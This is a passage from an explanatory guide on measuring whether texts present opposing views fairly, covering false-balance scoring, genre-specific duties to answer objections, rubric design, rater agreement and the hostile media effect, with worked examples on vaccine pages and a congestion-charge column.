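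Raters need a rule for counting experts who are uncertain. On taxi prices, leaving out the uncertain economists gives due shares of about 96 to 4, while splitting them equally between the two sides gives 91 to 9.

### Scoring a vaccine-safety page

Gerken's example of good practice is a page on the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia website. It describes the study that started the MMR scare, Andrew Wakefield's 1998 study of 12 children, eight of whom had autism. It points out that children get the vaccine at about the age when the first symptoms of autism appear, so some will show symptoms soon afterwards by coincidence. To test for a link, researchers would have to compare vaccinated with unvaccinated children, which Wakefield didn't do. The page then describes larger studies that found no link.

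A rater could set the due shares by counting studies. A 2019 CNN report that Gerken cites covered a new study that found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism, and quoted an expert who mentioned 17 earlier studies with the same result. The due shares are 100 to 0 if the rater leaves out Wakefield's study, which the journal retracted, and about 95 to 5 if the rater includes it. The table applies both splits to invented pages.

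| Page | Arguments against a link | Arguments for a link | D if due shares are 100 to 0 | D if due shares are 95 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presents an even debate | 5 | 5 | 50 | 45 |
| Corrects the myth, and the rater counts the myth | 9 | 1 | 10 | 5 |
| Corrects the myth, and the rater leaves it out | 9 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Gives only the evidence against a link | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The second row shows why step 3 is necessary. If raters counted the myth, an author could improve the score by deleting it, even though a worried parent may need to see it answered. With step 3, the page that corrects the myth still scores no better than the page that never mentions it, which is another reason to record separately whether the author answers the claim.

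### Scoring the congestion-charge column

The congestion-charge column is harder to score because its main question is whether the city should charge drivers. Traffic researchers may agree that buses would run faster, but that doesn't settle how much the cost to the hospital cleaner should matter. The main question has no due shares, so the column's deviation of 25 points from an even split measures how it leans but doesn't show that it is unfair. How much balance readers can expect from an opinion column also depends on the genre's conventions.

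A rater could score the factual questions separately, but the column has too few arguments on each. On whether shops would lose customers, for example, it gives one objection and a short reply. With only two or three arguments, adding or removing one would change the shares a lot. The score is more useful for long documents, or for many documents on the same question.

Suppose the rater treats the whole dispute as one question anyway and finds that 75% of the arguments in reliable sources support the charge. Six of the column's eight arguments (75%) also support it, so the deviation is zero, even though one of the two opposing arguments is the straw man about poisoning children. Without the straw man, six of the seven arguments (86%) would support the charge, and the deviation would be 11 points.

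### When the estimate of consensus is wrong

If there are two positions, an error in the due share changes a document's score by at most the same amount. But even a modest error can change which of two documents looks fairer. The table compares the column with an invented document in which 95% of the arguments support the charge.

| Due share for the charge | Deviation of the column (75% for) | Deviation of the rival (95% for) |
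|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 45 |
| 75% | 0 | 20 |
| 85% | 10 | 10 |
| 95% | 20 | 0 |

The column looks fairer than the rival if the true due share is below 85%, and less fair if it is above. Scoring more documents doesn't correct an error in the due share, because every document on the topic is compared with the same figure.

A range is safer than a single figure. If the evidence suggests a due share between 65% and 85%, the column falls within the range and the rater has no reason to flag it. The rival is at least ten points too high whichever figure in the range is right.

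A benchmark can also be accurate but address a different question from the one being scored. The economists voted on whether higher fares at busy times benefit taxi passengers. Although a weekday charge also puts a price on travel, their vote is weak evidence of whether it would hurt shops or low-paid workers. Using the vote to score the column would set the due shares at 96 to 4 and make the column seem 21 points too generous to opponents of the charge.

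### Scoring false balance directly

Instead of counting arguments, researchers can ask a language model to grade the false balance in a text. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) used this method to test whether three small open chatbots would retreat from the scientific consensus on climate change, vaccines and evolution when users expressed doubt. A language-model judge scored each answer from 0 to 3 for false balance and for fidelity to the consensus. Cheon also measured how often the answers used phrases that asserted the consensus, hedged or presented a false balance.

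The judge's scores barely changed with the user's level of scepticism, with false balance staying near the bottom of the scale and fidelity near the top. But one chatbot, Llama 3.1 8B, used more phrases asserting the consensus on climate change, at a rate that rose from 0.066 with neutral users to 0.185 with strongly sceptical ones. In a separate comparison of two answers to the same question, a judge also rated the answer to the sceptical user as more assertive in 63.6% of pairs.

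The rate of false-balance phrases hardly changed, so there was no increase in false balance for the judge to detect. The chatbot did support the consensus more firmly, but the judge missed this because answers already near the top of the fidelity scale had little room to rise. The problem may be smaller for web pages, which probably vary more in false balance than these answers did. Before relying on a four-point scale, researchers can check whether most of their documents get the same score. If so, a finer scale or a comparison of pairs may show differences that the four-point scale does not.

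Phrase counts can mislead too. Cheon combined the three rates into one figure by adding hedging and false balance, then subtracting assertion. That figure falls when a text asserts the consensus more often, even if its false balance stays the same, so each rate should be scored separately. A program that counts phrases could also mistake a correction for false balance. "Some doctors say the vaccine causes autism" might appear in a text that treats both sides as equally credible, or it might open a page explaining why those doctors are wrong.

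## Adjusting the standard to the kind of document

A scoring method has to let some kinds of document leave out opposing views without excusing authors who misreport them. In a court case over a congestion charge, for example, the city's lawyers can defend the charge without mentioning a hospital cleaner who can't avoid it, because her union's lawyers will speak for her. A reporter who leaves her out of a story about the case has missed one side of it.

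### The argument that every author owes an answer

The philosopher Ralph Johnson argued in *Manifest Rationality* (2000) that an argument has two parts. The "illative core" is the conclusion and the reasons for it. The "dialectical tier" is the author's replies to objections and alternative positions. Aikin (2018), in *Why the Dialectical Tier is an Epistemic Animal*, reconstructs the case for requiring both, which runs roughly as follows:

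1. An argument should persuade people rationally, and they should be able to see that it does.
2. There can be good arguments for and against any view, so readers may already have an objection in mind.
3. Until the author deals with that objection, those readers can't see why they should accept the conclusion.
4. An argument therefore needs a dialectical tier.

Johnson was thinking of written texts such as editorials, books and journal articles. In *The Dialectical Tier Revisited* (2002), he takes an example from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*. Mill argues that anyone who silences an opinion assumes their own infallibility. He then raises the objection that public authorities always act on their own judgement, so banning a false opinion assumes no more infallibility than their other decisions do. Mill answers that banning an opinion assumes "very much more".

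According to Johnson, Mill could have misstated the objection, answered it badly or overlooked a more important one. Johnson's criteria of accuracy, adequacy and appropriateness therefore match the questions of whether a text states opposing views faithfully, answers them and mentions them. The criteria don't cover how much room those views get or how they are worded.

### Where the duty stops

Trudy Govier objected that a reply to an objection is itself an argument. If every argument needs replies to objections, each reply needs further replies, and the author can never finish. Govier (1998) also thought it unrealistic to expect authors to answer every objection to their main argument.

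Johnson replied that he had meant only the model case of an argument, and admitted that his book was confusing on this point. He also noted that reasons raise the same problem, since each reason could need a further reason, and whatever stops that regress should stop this one too. Aikin adds that authors can stop for practical reasons if they are willing to continue when someone raises a new question.

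Raters can avoid the regress by checking only each objection and its reply. Deciding which objections the author had to answer is harder. Finocchiaro summarises three principles from Johnson, which say that the duty to answer an objection is greater when the objection is stronger, closer to the author's position or more prominent in the debate. The cleaner's complaint meets all three conditions if her union has raised it publicly. A complaint that the scheme has a silly name is weak, even if it is just as prominent.

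Jonathan Adler criticized the burden that answering objections places on an arguer. According to Aikin, Adler argued that inquiry depends on a division of labour, and that an arguer with good reason to think an objection fails may dismiss it without explaining why. Aikin responds that a reader who thinks the objection is sound isn't justified in accepting the conclusion until somebody answers it, even if the author knows the objection is bad.

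Adler's argument is strongest when someone else presents the opposing case to the same reader. A judge, for example, receives briefs from both sides. But a columnist's readers may never see an opponent's column, so the columnist can't rely on someone else to raise the objections.

Goodwin (2013), in *Norms of advocacy*, draws on the professional ethics of law and public relations to argue that advocates must make the best case for their side while protecting the integrity of the system they work in. A brief can usually leave out the cleaner without damaging that system, but misquoting the union does damage it, because the judge relies on both sides to report the dispute accurately. Court rules forbid some omissions. US lawyers, for example, generally have to tell the judge about binding legal authority that directly contradicts their case if the other side hasn't cited it.

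### What eight kinds of document owe

In another paper, Goodwin holds that only some arguers have a duty to reply to objections, depending on the context. The table lists the proposed questions for each kind of document, chosen from the five based on what its readers expect and whether they are likely to hear the other side elsewhere.

| Document | Mention | Faithful statement | Answer | Room | Even-handed wording |
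|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News report | Yes | Yes | Waived | Yes | Yes |
| Encyclopedia entry | Yes | Yes | Waived | Yes | Yes |
| Opinion column | Yes | Yes | Yes | Waived | Partly |
| Legal brief | Waived | Yes | Waived | Waived | Partly |
| Sermon | Waived | Yes | Waived | Waived | Partly |
| Product review | Partly | Yes | Waived | Waived | Waived |
| Textbook chapter | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
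| Research paper | Yes | Yes | Yes | Waived | Yes |

**News reports and encyclopedia entries.** Reporters and encyclopedia editors report the answers other people have given to a view, and correct claims that the evidence contradicts. They don't have to refute the view themselves.

**Opinion columns.** A columnist can spend most of the space on one side but should state and answer the main objection. "Partly" under wording means the columnist can call a policy foolish but shouldn't insult its supporters. The same applies to briefs and sermons.

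**Sermons.** A preacher speaks mostly to people who share a faith and doesn't have to make the case for atheism. But a preacher who describes what atheists believe must get it right, especially since there may be no atheist present to correct a mistake. If the sermon tells the congregation how to vote on a congestion charge, raters should score that part by the standard for opinion columns.

**Product reviews.** A customer who describes using a kettle doesn't need to survey other opinions. Palomino and colleagues cite two studies in which customers typically found one-sided reviews more helpful than two-sided ones. But a professional reviewer who recommends one kettle out of ten should mention a serious drawback that other testers found.

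**Textbook chapters.** Students are unlikely to notice what a chapter leaves out, so all five questions apply to topics on which experts disagree. On other topics, the expert consensus determines how much space each view gets.

**Research papers** should address contrary findings and rival explanations. Johnson quotes the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who says that scholars are expected to report the existing findings behind predictable objections when they first defend a conclusion, not only after critics respond. The space this takes depends on the number of objections, so it would make no sense to require equal space for each side.

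### Whether answering objections costs advocates support

Advocates might resist these duties if answering opponents made them less persuasive. O'Keefe (2002), in *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct*, reports his 1999 meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) comparing one-sided messages, which ignore opposing arguments, with two kinds of two-sided message. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, later reanalysed all 107 studies (20,111 participants).

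| Message compared with a one-sided one | Studies | Average effect (r) |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions opposing arguments and refutes them | 42 | 0.08 |
| Mentions opposing arguments without refuting them | 65 | −0.05 |
| Both kinds together | 107 | −0.002 |

Each effect is a correlation (r), and a positive value means the two-sided message was more persuasive. Both effects are small. If two equal groups read the two messages and half of all readers were persuaded, an r of 0.08 would mean that 54% of those who read the refutation were persuaded, compared with 46% of those who read the one-sided message.

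On average, advocates gain a little by raising an objection they can refute, and do better to leave out one they can't. But the results vary so widely that an individual author can't count on either tactic. O'Keefe and Hoeken estimate that the effect in a new study could plausibly fall between −0.28 and 0.27.

The audience may matter. Xu and Petty (2024), in *Two-Sided Messages Promote Openness for a Variety of Deeply Entrenched Attitudes*, found across three studies with 963 participants that two-sided messages could make people with strong attitudes more open to the contrary position. The quality of the opposing arguments matters too. In an experiment described in BPS's *People on opposite sides*, a two-sided message that included only weak opposing points, such as that guns make upsetting loud noises, worked no better than a one-sided message.

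These averages give advocates a reason to answer the easy objections and skip the hard ones. They also make it slightly risky for an author to concede an objection they can't answer. A rubric for opinion columns should therefore measure whether the author dealt with the main objection, and shouldn't mark down an author who admits that part of it still stands.

Readers seem to think less of people who misrepresent their opponents. In *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success*, Ramy Younis had participants read exchanges between two speakers who favoured different charities. The second speaker restated the first speaker's case accurately, misrepresented it or didn't restate it, and then gave the same argument each time. On a seven-point scale, 200 participants rated the speaker who misrepresented the case 0.39 points less trustworthy than the accurate one and 0.35 points less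 trustworthy than the one who didn't restate it. The ratings of the latter two didn't differ significantly. Another 200 participants rated misrepresentation 0.74 points less reasonable than accurate restatement and 0.67 points less reasonable than no restatement.

These ratings fit a standard that lets some authors omit the other side but lets no author distort it. However, the participants had just read what the first speaker really said. Newspaper readers usually haven't read the original argument, so they may keep trusting a columnist who distorts it, even though the participants lost trust in speakers who did the same.

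### Three designs for a scoring system

Suppose the city's legal brief and a news report both quote the shopkeepers accurately and leave out the cleaner. Three possible designs would treat them differently.

| Design | Legal brief | News report |
|---|---|---|
| One standard for all documents | Loses marks for the omission | Loses the same marks |
| A separate rubric for each genre | Loses no marks | Loses marks |
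| Common faithfulness score, coverage judged by genre | Faithfulness 3, coverage waived | Faithfulness 3, coverage fails |

A single standard for all documents is the simplest to apply, and raters don't have to identify the genre. But it penalises a legal brief for arguing one side, which is what a brief is supposed to do. Filtering a collection of documents by these scores would remove many briefs and sermons because of their genre.

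Separate rubrics avoid this and can go into more detail. A rubric for research papers could ask about contrary findings, for example, and one for product reviews about known defects. But somebody has to write and test each rubric, and a score of 3 for a sermon may not mean the same as a 3 for a textbook. Misidentifying the genre can also change the whole score.

The third design is the best starting point. It uses the four-point faithfulness scale for every document and varies only what the author has to cover. If a program assigns 10% of documents to the wrong genre, their coverage scores may be wrong, but their faithfulness scores are unaffected. Raters can also compare how faithfully lawyers and columnists report their opponents.

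A document that never describes an opposing view has nothing to score for faithfulness, so raters should leave that score blank. Giving it full marks would reward the omission. Somebody also has to decide which duties to waive for each genre, and waiving too many could hide serious omissions.

### Rescoring the column as a news report

Suppose a newspaper prints the congestion-charge column, word for word, as a news report.

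| Question | As an opinion column | As a news report |
|---|---|---|
| Mention | Fails, because the cleaner's objection is missing | Fails for the same reason |
| Faithful statement | 3 for the shopkeepers' objection, 1 for the straw man | The same scores |
| Answer | Answers the shopkeepers | Waived, but the reply needs a source |
| Room | Waived | Six arguments to two, which an editor should review |
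| Even-handed wording | Fails on "poison" | Fails on "poison" and on the author's support for the charge |

The kind of document matters most when judging the reply to the shopkeepers. A columnist who writes "But most of their customers already arrive on foot or by bus" is meeting a duty to answer their objection, while a reporter who writes the same sentence without a source is taking sides. The reporter could fix this by attributing the claim to a survey and asking the shopkeepers to respond to it.

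Attributing the straw man to the campaign wouldn't make it fair. Suppose the reporter wrote, "The campaign for the charge said that opponents think drivers have a right to poison children." That could accurately report what the campaign said, but it would still give readers a false account of the opponents. The campaign's restatement scores 1, and the reporter should add what the opponents actually asked for.

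The six-to-two split doesn't prove that the report is unfair, but it gives an editor a reason to check whether the reporter spoke to enough opponents.

### Advocacy that looks like reporting

Some advocates publish campaign material as news. Suppose a group that supports the charge runs a website called the *City Traffic Monitor*, with headlines, datelines and quotations, and doesn't say who pays for it. Raters who classified its articles by purpose would call them advocacy and waive the questions about mention and room. The group would get the more lenient standard because it had misled its readers.

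Raters should therefore score a document as the genre it appears to be, and record its apparent purpose separately. A mismatch between the two is itself a warning sign. If the same article were headed "Why we support the charge", raters would make the allowances they make for advocacy, because readers would know to look elsewhere for the other side.

Existing labels for web pages only partly capture such a mismatch. Idahl and colleagues define content type by a document's structure and purpose together, and score commercial bias separately on a five-level scale. The commercial score could help identify a kettle review that is really an advertisement, but it wasn't designed to detect a noncommercial political campaign.

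### Pages that mix genres

A single web page can contain a news report, an editorial and readers' comments. Idahl and colleagues let a document have more than one of their 18 content types. They measure agreement by dividing the number of labels that two annotations share by the number that appear in either. If one annotation has the labels "news" and "opinion" and the other has only "news", the agreement is 0.5.

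Labels for a whole page don't distinguish its parts. If a reader's comment under a fair news report contains the sentence about poisoning children, a program that scores the page as one text could count that sentence against the reporter. Raters should divide the page wherever the author changes, score each part by its own standard and keep the scores separate.

Some texts mix reporting and opinion without clearly separating them. In a "news analysis", a reporter might describe the council's vote in one sentence and recommend the charge in the next. If readers can't easily tell the reporting from the opinion, raters should apply the news standard to the whole piece and check whether the author has answered the main objection to any recommendation.

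## Writing the rubric and collecting human ratings

Raters who know how a document should present opposing views still need instructions for scoring it. An instruction like "Rate how biased this column is" leaves each rater to decide what bias means. A written definition doesn't fully solve this, because researchers define the same kind of bias in different ways, and the definition they choose changes the ratings.

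### How the definition changes the ratings

In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, Wessel, Spinde and colleagues measured this effect in an experiment. They chose four kinds of bias and 300 news articles from 39 outlets. For each kind of bias, they defined three different faults. Each definition had a short version with one example and a long version with more explanation and three examples. Each of 354 US participants received one definition for each kind of bias, read six articles and rated on a six-point scale how far they agreed that each article contained each kind of bias. This produced 8,496 ratings.

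Four language models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B) then rated every article under all 24 definitions, which added 28,800 ratings. The full dataset is called MUDD. In the table, the gap is the difference between the highest and lowest average rating among the three faults.

| Kind of bias | Faults defined | Gap, people | Gap, models | Agreement between people (alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
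| Linguistic | Loaded words; grammar that hides who acted; demeaning labels | 0.84 | 1.08 to 1.47 | 0.17 |
| Gender | Few women or men among the experts; stereotypes; irrelevant personal details | 0.34 | 0.06 to 0.96 | 0.11 |
| Political | Uneven praise and blame; choice of issues; slanted interpretation | 0.19 | 0.37 to 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Context | Missing facts; unequal treatment of sources; needless emotional detail | 0.21 | 0.71 to 0.78 | 0.18 |

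The choice of fault affected ratings for all four kinds of bias. Longer definitions changed ratings only for linguistic bias, raising the average from 3.24 to 3.50. Participants found all 24 definitions about equally clear, so confusion doesn't explain the differences in ratings.

Three raters scoring the congestion-charge column for "context bias" could each judge something different. One looking for missing facts would mark it down for leaving out the hospital cleaner. Another looking for unequal treatment of sources would notice the six-to-two split and the straw man. A third looking for needless emotional detail might find little, since children's asthma is relevant to the case for the charge.

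The low agreement on context bias is discouraging for anyone scoring how writers treat opposing views, because that category includes unequal treatment of sources. But the 0.18 combines all three context definitions, so agreement on sources alone could be higher or lower. The agreement figures also come from the 15% of article-definition combinations that two to four people rated.

The choice of definition affected models' ratings 1.3 to 4 times as strongly as people's. The exception was Llama on gender bias, where it gave nearly every article the lowest rating. Wessel and colleagues suspect that people bring a general idea of bias to the task, while models follow the definition's wording more literally. GPT-4o and Claude agreed closely with each other (correlations of 0.73 to 0.82), but models' ratings correlated with people's at only 0.26 to 0.51. Two models that agree may therefore both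 differ from human raters.

### Why the NewsBench experts agreed more

*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher agreement on whether a text is neutral. The benchmark rates chatbots' answers to political questions, so its results don't cover newspaper columns, but its method of collecting ratings could work for documents.

The team interviewed senior journalists, policy experts and intelligence professionals about how they judge political information, and turned the answers into guidelines. Subject specialists tested the guidelines, and the team revised them until agreement stabilized. The neutrality guideline became a flowchart that ends in a yes-or-no verdict. The rater first sorts the user's question by type, such as factual, loaded or open-ended, and then applies the rules for that type. For example, if the question contains a loaded premise, the chatbot should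 correct it without overcorrecting.

Agreement among the specialists, measured by alpha, was 0.79 on about 300 answers used to develop the method and 0.72 on about 160 new ones. A language-model judge then reached an F1 of 0.85 against the final labels.

Several differences between the studies could explain the gap in agreement. NewsBench used experts, while MUDD used members of the public who each read six articles. The experts chose between two verdicts on an answer to a known question, whereas MUDD's participants rated whole news articles on a six-point scale. The experts also had a decision procedure as well as a definition.

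Adjudication, in which a senior expert settles disagreements, probably affected the judge's score more than it affected the experts' agreement. The experts' alpha is calculated from their independent verdicts before adjudication, but the judge is scored against the adjudicated labels, which are more consistent. Reviewing disagreements during development also helped the team improve the guidelines.

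Expertise alone doesn't guarantee agreement. *Enhancing Media Literacy* (2024) reports an alpha of 0.40 among five trained experts who labelled news sentences as biased or unbiased for the BABE dataset. NewsBench's experts reached only 0.39 on new examples when they checked whether factual claims were true. They had recorded their reasons, so Wilde and colleagues could see that most of the disagreement was about how strictly to apply the standard, such as how much evidence a claim about "most states" needs.

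Detailed instructions seem to matter more. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 60 people to three groups that labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
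| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

This is compatible with MUDD's finding that longer definitions made little difference, because its long definitions explained the same fault at greater length and deliberately avoided difficult cases. Guidelines can instead explain how to decide those cases, where raters are most likely to disagree. A rubric for opposing views therefore needs rules for borderline texts more than longer definitions.

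High agreement doesn't show that the rules are right, since raters can apply a bad rule consistently. Röttger and colleagues point out that written guidelines let other people see and challenge the belief behind the labels. NewsBench keeps its full flowcharts private, so outsiders can't do this or reuse the method. Wilde and colleagues do describe some of the rules and accept that reasonable people could draw the lines elsewhere.

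### A rubric with five scores

The rubric can have five scores: presence (whether the text mentions the opposing views), faithfulness (whether it states them faithfully), answer (whether it answers them), weight (how much room it gives them) and wording. Before rating begins, somebody who knows the dispute should prepare a reference sheet that lists the opponents' main objections, with quotations from people who hold them. For any factual question where the share of room a view is due can be estimated, the sheet should also give a range for that share. Without the sheet, raters who seem to disagree about the text might actually disagree about the dispute.

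| Score | What the rater scores | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | Each objection on the sheet | 0: readers wouldn't learn of it. 1: the text names it but gives no reason for it. 2: the text gives the objection and a reason. |
| Faithfulness | Each view the author attributes to opponents | 1: invented or distorted. 2: real but weakest. 3: faithful. 4: strongest faithful version. |
| Answer | Each listed objection that the text mentions | 0: no reply. 1: a reply that would fit any objection. 2: a reply to the reason given, or an admission that the objection stands. |
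| Weight | The whole document | 0: a view's share is more than 10 points outside its due range. 1: up to 10 points outside. 2: every view is within its range. |
| Wording | The whole document | 0: insults or mocks opponents. 1: loaded words, but only about policies or arguments. 2: even-handed. |

The rubric also needs rules for cases that the scales don't settle:

- A distorted version of an objection doesn't count towards presence.
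- The rater leaves a score blank if the text contains nothing to score, and marks faithfulness "cannot tell" if the sheet has no relevant evidence.
- The rater quotes the passage behind every score except a zero for something missing.
- The document's genre determines which scores count. For an opinion column, the rater records the number of arguments on each side but doesn't score weight, and a 1 for wording is acceptable.

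The 10-point limit for weight is arbitrary, and a project should test other limits before relying on it.

Suppose the sheet for the congestion charge lists two main objections, the cost to low-paid workers and the loss of trade for small shops. The column would get these scores:

| Item | Presence | Faithfulness | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The charge falls hardest on low-paid workers | 0 | Blank | Blank |
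| Small shops would lose customers | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| "Drivers have a right to poison children" | Not on the sheet | 1 | Not scored |

The rater notes six arguments to two without scoring weight, and gives wording a 0 because the sentence about poison insults opponents.

If the columnist deleted that sentence, the 1 for faithfulness would disappear and wording would rise to 2, but presence would still be 0 for low-paid workers. Adding "some people worry about low-paid workers" would raise presence to 1. A 2 would require explaining the objection, for example by describing the cleaner whose shift starts before the first bus.

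### Specific questions before an overall verdict

Raters should give these scores before any overall verdict. Litovsky (2021), in *(Mis)perception of bias in print media*, asked 102 people about a news report of a knife attack in Israel. People who began with eight specific questions, on things such as the headline and missing information, rated the article's bias at 3.13 on average on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 4.56 for those who began with questions about the article as a whole.

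Question order also affected the scores. People who judged the article as a whole first gave higher scores on the specific questions, averaging 3.90 compared with 3.13. People who answered the specific questions first gave slightly lower overall judgements, but the difference was not significant.

Participants could see the article only while answering the specific questions, so part of the gap between 3.13 and 4.56 may come from rereading it. Whether or not rereading contributed, the result supports having raters work with the text open.

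Litovsky also found that a reported flaw isn't always a bias. When people gave a high score on a specific question, they said about 20% of the time that the flaw favoured neither side. For the photograph, the figure was 59%. Raters should therefore record which side, if any, a flaw harms, or a badly written report could look one-sided.

### When both sides see hostile coverage

Careful instructions may not be enough if raters have strong feelings about the dispute. In *The Hostile Media Phenomenon*, Vallone, Ross and Lepper (1985) showed the same 36 minutes of television news about the 1982 massacre of civilians in Beirut refugee camps to 144 Stanford students, some of whom came from pro-Arab and pro-Israeli associations.

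| | Pro-Israeli students | Neutral or mixed | Pro-Arab students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias (1 = against Israel, 5 = fair, 9 = for Israel) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| References to Israel they recalled as favourable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| References to Israel they recalled as unfavourable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Neutral viewers they expected to turn against Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |

Each group of partisans thought the coverage favoured the other side, a pattern researchers now call the hostile media effect. Vallone and colleagues found two causes. The groups remembered the content differently, as the table shows, and they judged it by different standards. Someone who thinks the truth is almost entirely on one side will find an even-handed report unfair to that side. The groups' ratings of bias still differed after a statistical adjustment for what each group remembered.

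Students who rated themselves as more knowledgeable saw more bias against their own side. Choosing raters for their knowledge could therefore make the problem worse unless both sides are represented.

MUDD seems to contradict this. After accounting for the definitions, Wessel and colleagues found that any effect of political orientation on ratings was within 0.10 points on the six-point scale. But Vallone and colleagues recruited partisans in a bitter dispute, while MUDD's participants were chosen to resemble the US population and read articles on many topics. Vallone and colleagues had also found no general effect in earlier pilot studies of articles about the 1980 presidential election, which few participants still cared strongly about.

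Opposite reactions could also have cancelled out in MUDD. Suppose liberals rate conservative articles half a point higher than conservatives do, and rate liberal articles half a point lower. If there were equal numbers of each, the two groups' average ratings would be the same. MUDD's result therefore doesn't show that raters with opposing views will agree about a particular column.

An outlet's name can affect ratings even when the text is the same. Lo Iacono and Dores Cruz (2022), in *Hostile media perception affects news bias, but not news sharing intentions*, showed 817 Americans a short, neutral report about the police under either a CNN or a Fox News label. When the report was about an officer killing a civilian, each step towards the conservative end of a seven-point scale of political leaning raised perceived bias (rated from 0 to 4) by 0.17 points under the CNN label, but made almost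 no difference under the Fox label. When the report was about an officer saving a life, the label didn't significantly change the effect of political leaning.

Raters should therefore see the text without the outlet's name or logo. They still need to know whether it appeared as news or opinion.

### Choosing and balancing raters

Rater panels often lean politically to one side unless researchers balance them. Most of the crowdworkers who labelled sentences for *MBIC* (2021), a media bias dataset, were liberal. Nearly half the raters for a Dutch news dataset described in *DpgMedia2019* (2019) placed themselves on the left, and about 20% on the right. The researchers considered adjusting these ratings for political leaning but left them unchanged because they didn't know how best to do it.

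Even trained annotators can confuse their own views with a fault in the text. In the BASIL project, Fan and colleagues found that annotators sometimes marked mentions of policies they disliked as negative bias. A liberal annotator might read a plain statement that a politician supports an anti-abortion law as an attack on that politician.

The Beirut ratings show how much the mix of raters can affect the average. A panel with equal numbers of pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students would give an average of (2.9 + 6.7) / 2 = 4.8, close to the "fair" rating of 5. With three pro-Israeli students for every pro-Arab one, the average would be 3.85, and the same broadcasts would look biased against Israel. Even the balanced panel's average isn't necessarily accurate, because it depends on how strongly each side feels. The neutral students' average of 3.8 isn't a safe standard either. Vallone and colleagues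 warn that people who call themselves neutral may lean one way without realising it.

Projects should balance raters by their views on the issue in the document. A panel with equal numbers from the left and right could still consist mostly of drivers who oppose a congestion charge. For the column, a project could recruit two supporters of the charge, two opponents and one person with no strong view. It should ask raters for their opinions before showing them any texts. Lo Iacono and Dores Cruz asked two to three weeks in advance, so that the report couldn't influence the answers.

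The number of raters depends on how well they agree. If single raters have reliability r, the average of k raters has a reliability of:

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If we treat MUDD's alphas as estimates of r, reaching a reliability of 0.80 would take four raters for political bias and 19 for context bias. More raters reduce random errors but don't correct a leaning that most raters share. Better guidelines may also be cheaper than another 15 raters. *Neural Media Bias Detection Using Distant Supervision With BABE* (2022) used five raters as a compromise.

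Raters also need to practice on texts about other disputes and then take a test. MBIC's crowdworkers answered a question about the instructions and had to reread them if they got it wrong. Long sessions are risky. MUDD's participants spent 41% less time on their sixth article than on their first, although their ratings showed no steady drift.

### Settling disagreements without hiding them

Adjudication works best when it keeps a record of why people disagreed:

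1. **Score alone.** Each rater submits scores and quotations before any discussion. BABE's experts also worked this way.
2. **Measure agreement.** Calculate alpha for each of the five scores from these independent ratings.
3. **Find the cause.** Ask the raters to explain their scores. BABE kept only labels that the annotators could justify, and discarded one annotator's work entirely.
4. **Fix what can be fixed.** If a rater overlooked a passage, correct the score. If the rubric is unclear, rewrite the rule and rescore every text it affects.
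5. **Adjudicate the rest.** Someone who didn't rate the text chooses a final score, and the project keeps the originals.
6. **Test the final rubric** on new texts with new raters. People who helped write the rules may agree because they remember the discussions.

Röttger and colleagues argue that how a project treats the remaining disagreement should depend on what the labels are for. If the project wants to apply one standard consistently, disagreement is a sign that a rater made a mistake or the guidelines need work. If it wants to know what different people believe, the disagreement is part of the result, and a single label would hide it. Surveying beliefs properly takes dozens or even hundreds of raters for each text, which few projects can afford.

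A rubric for fair presentation needs both approaches. An adjudicator can settle whether the column mentions low-paid workers, because that is a factual question. Faithfulness is different because it depends on whether opponents of the charge accept the restatement of their view. Suppose two supporters of the charge give a restatement 4 and two opponents give it 1. The average is 2.5, the same as if the scores had been 2, 2, 3 and 3, but it hides the fact that only the supporters, who disagree with the restated view, think it was described well. The project should report each side's average separately and check the opponents' reasons against the reference sheet.

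Weighting scores by raters' confidence won't resolve such disagreements. In MUDD, confident participants gave more extreme ratings, but Wessel and colleagues found no sign that they agreed more with one another.

### Scores or comparisons

Raters could instead read two documents and say which is worse. Haak and Schaer (2025), in *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification*, argue that this is easier because a rater scoring a single text has to compare it with an imaginary standard. People's standards can differ widely. In a study of aesthetic judgements, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), raters' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale. One rater gave extreme scores 10% of the time and another 81%. Raters who compared pairs agreed more closely on the ranking.

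To turn choices into scores, researchers can use the formula that Suresh and colleagues used for Wikipedia revisions. It finds the scores that best explain which text won each comparison. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, cite several studies in which people's comparisons produced more robust rankings than their direct ratings.

The main drawback is the number of pairs. With n texts there are n(n − 1)/2, so 1,000 columns make 499,500 pairs. Raters don't need to see them all. One dataset that Licht and colleagues used contains 334 survey answers and 6,489 comparisons, about 12% of the possible pairs. In simulations with 1,000 texts, Haak and Schaer found that 12,000 comparisons produced a ranking that correlated at 0.92 with the true order. Ranking texts in lists of ten did slightly better (0.93) at an estimated eighth of the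 cost. But human raters get tired, unlike simulated ones, and may struggle to keep ten long columns in mind.

Comparing pairs of columns works best for rating wording, since people may agree that one column is more insulting than another without agreeing on what deserves a 1. Including a few texts with agreed scores would show where the acceptable range begins. Presence, faithfulness and answer need direct scores, because the rater has to check each objection against the reference sheet. Asking which of two columns is more one-sided overall would leave bias undefined again, and Palomino and colleagues' untrained readers did little better than chance at that task.

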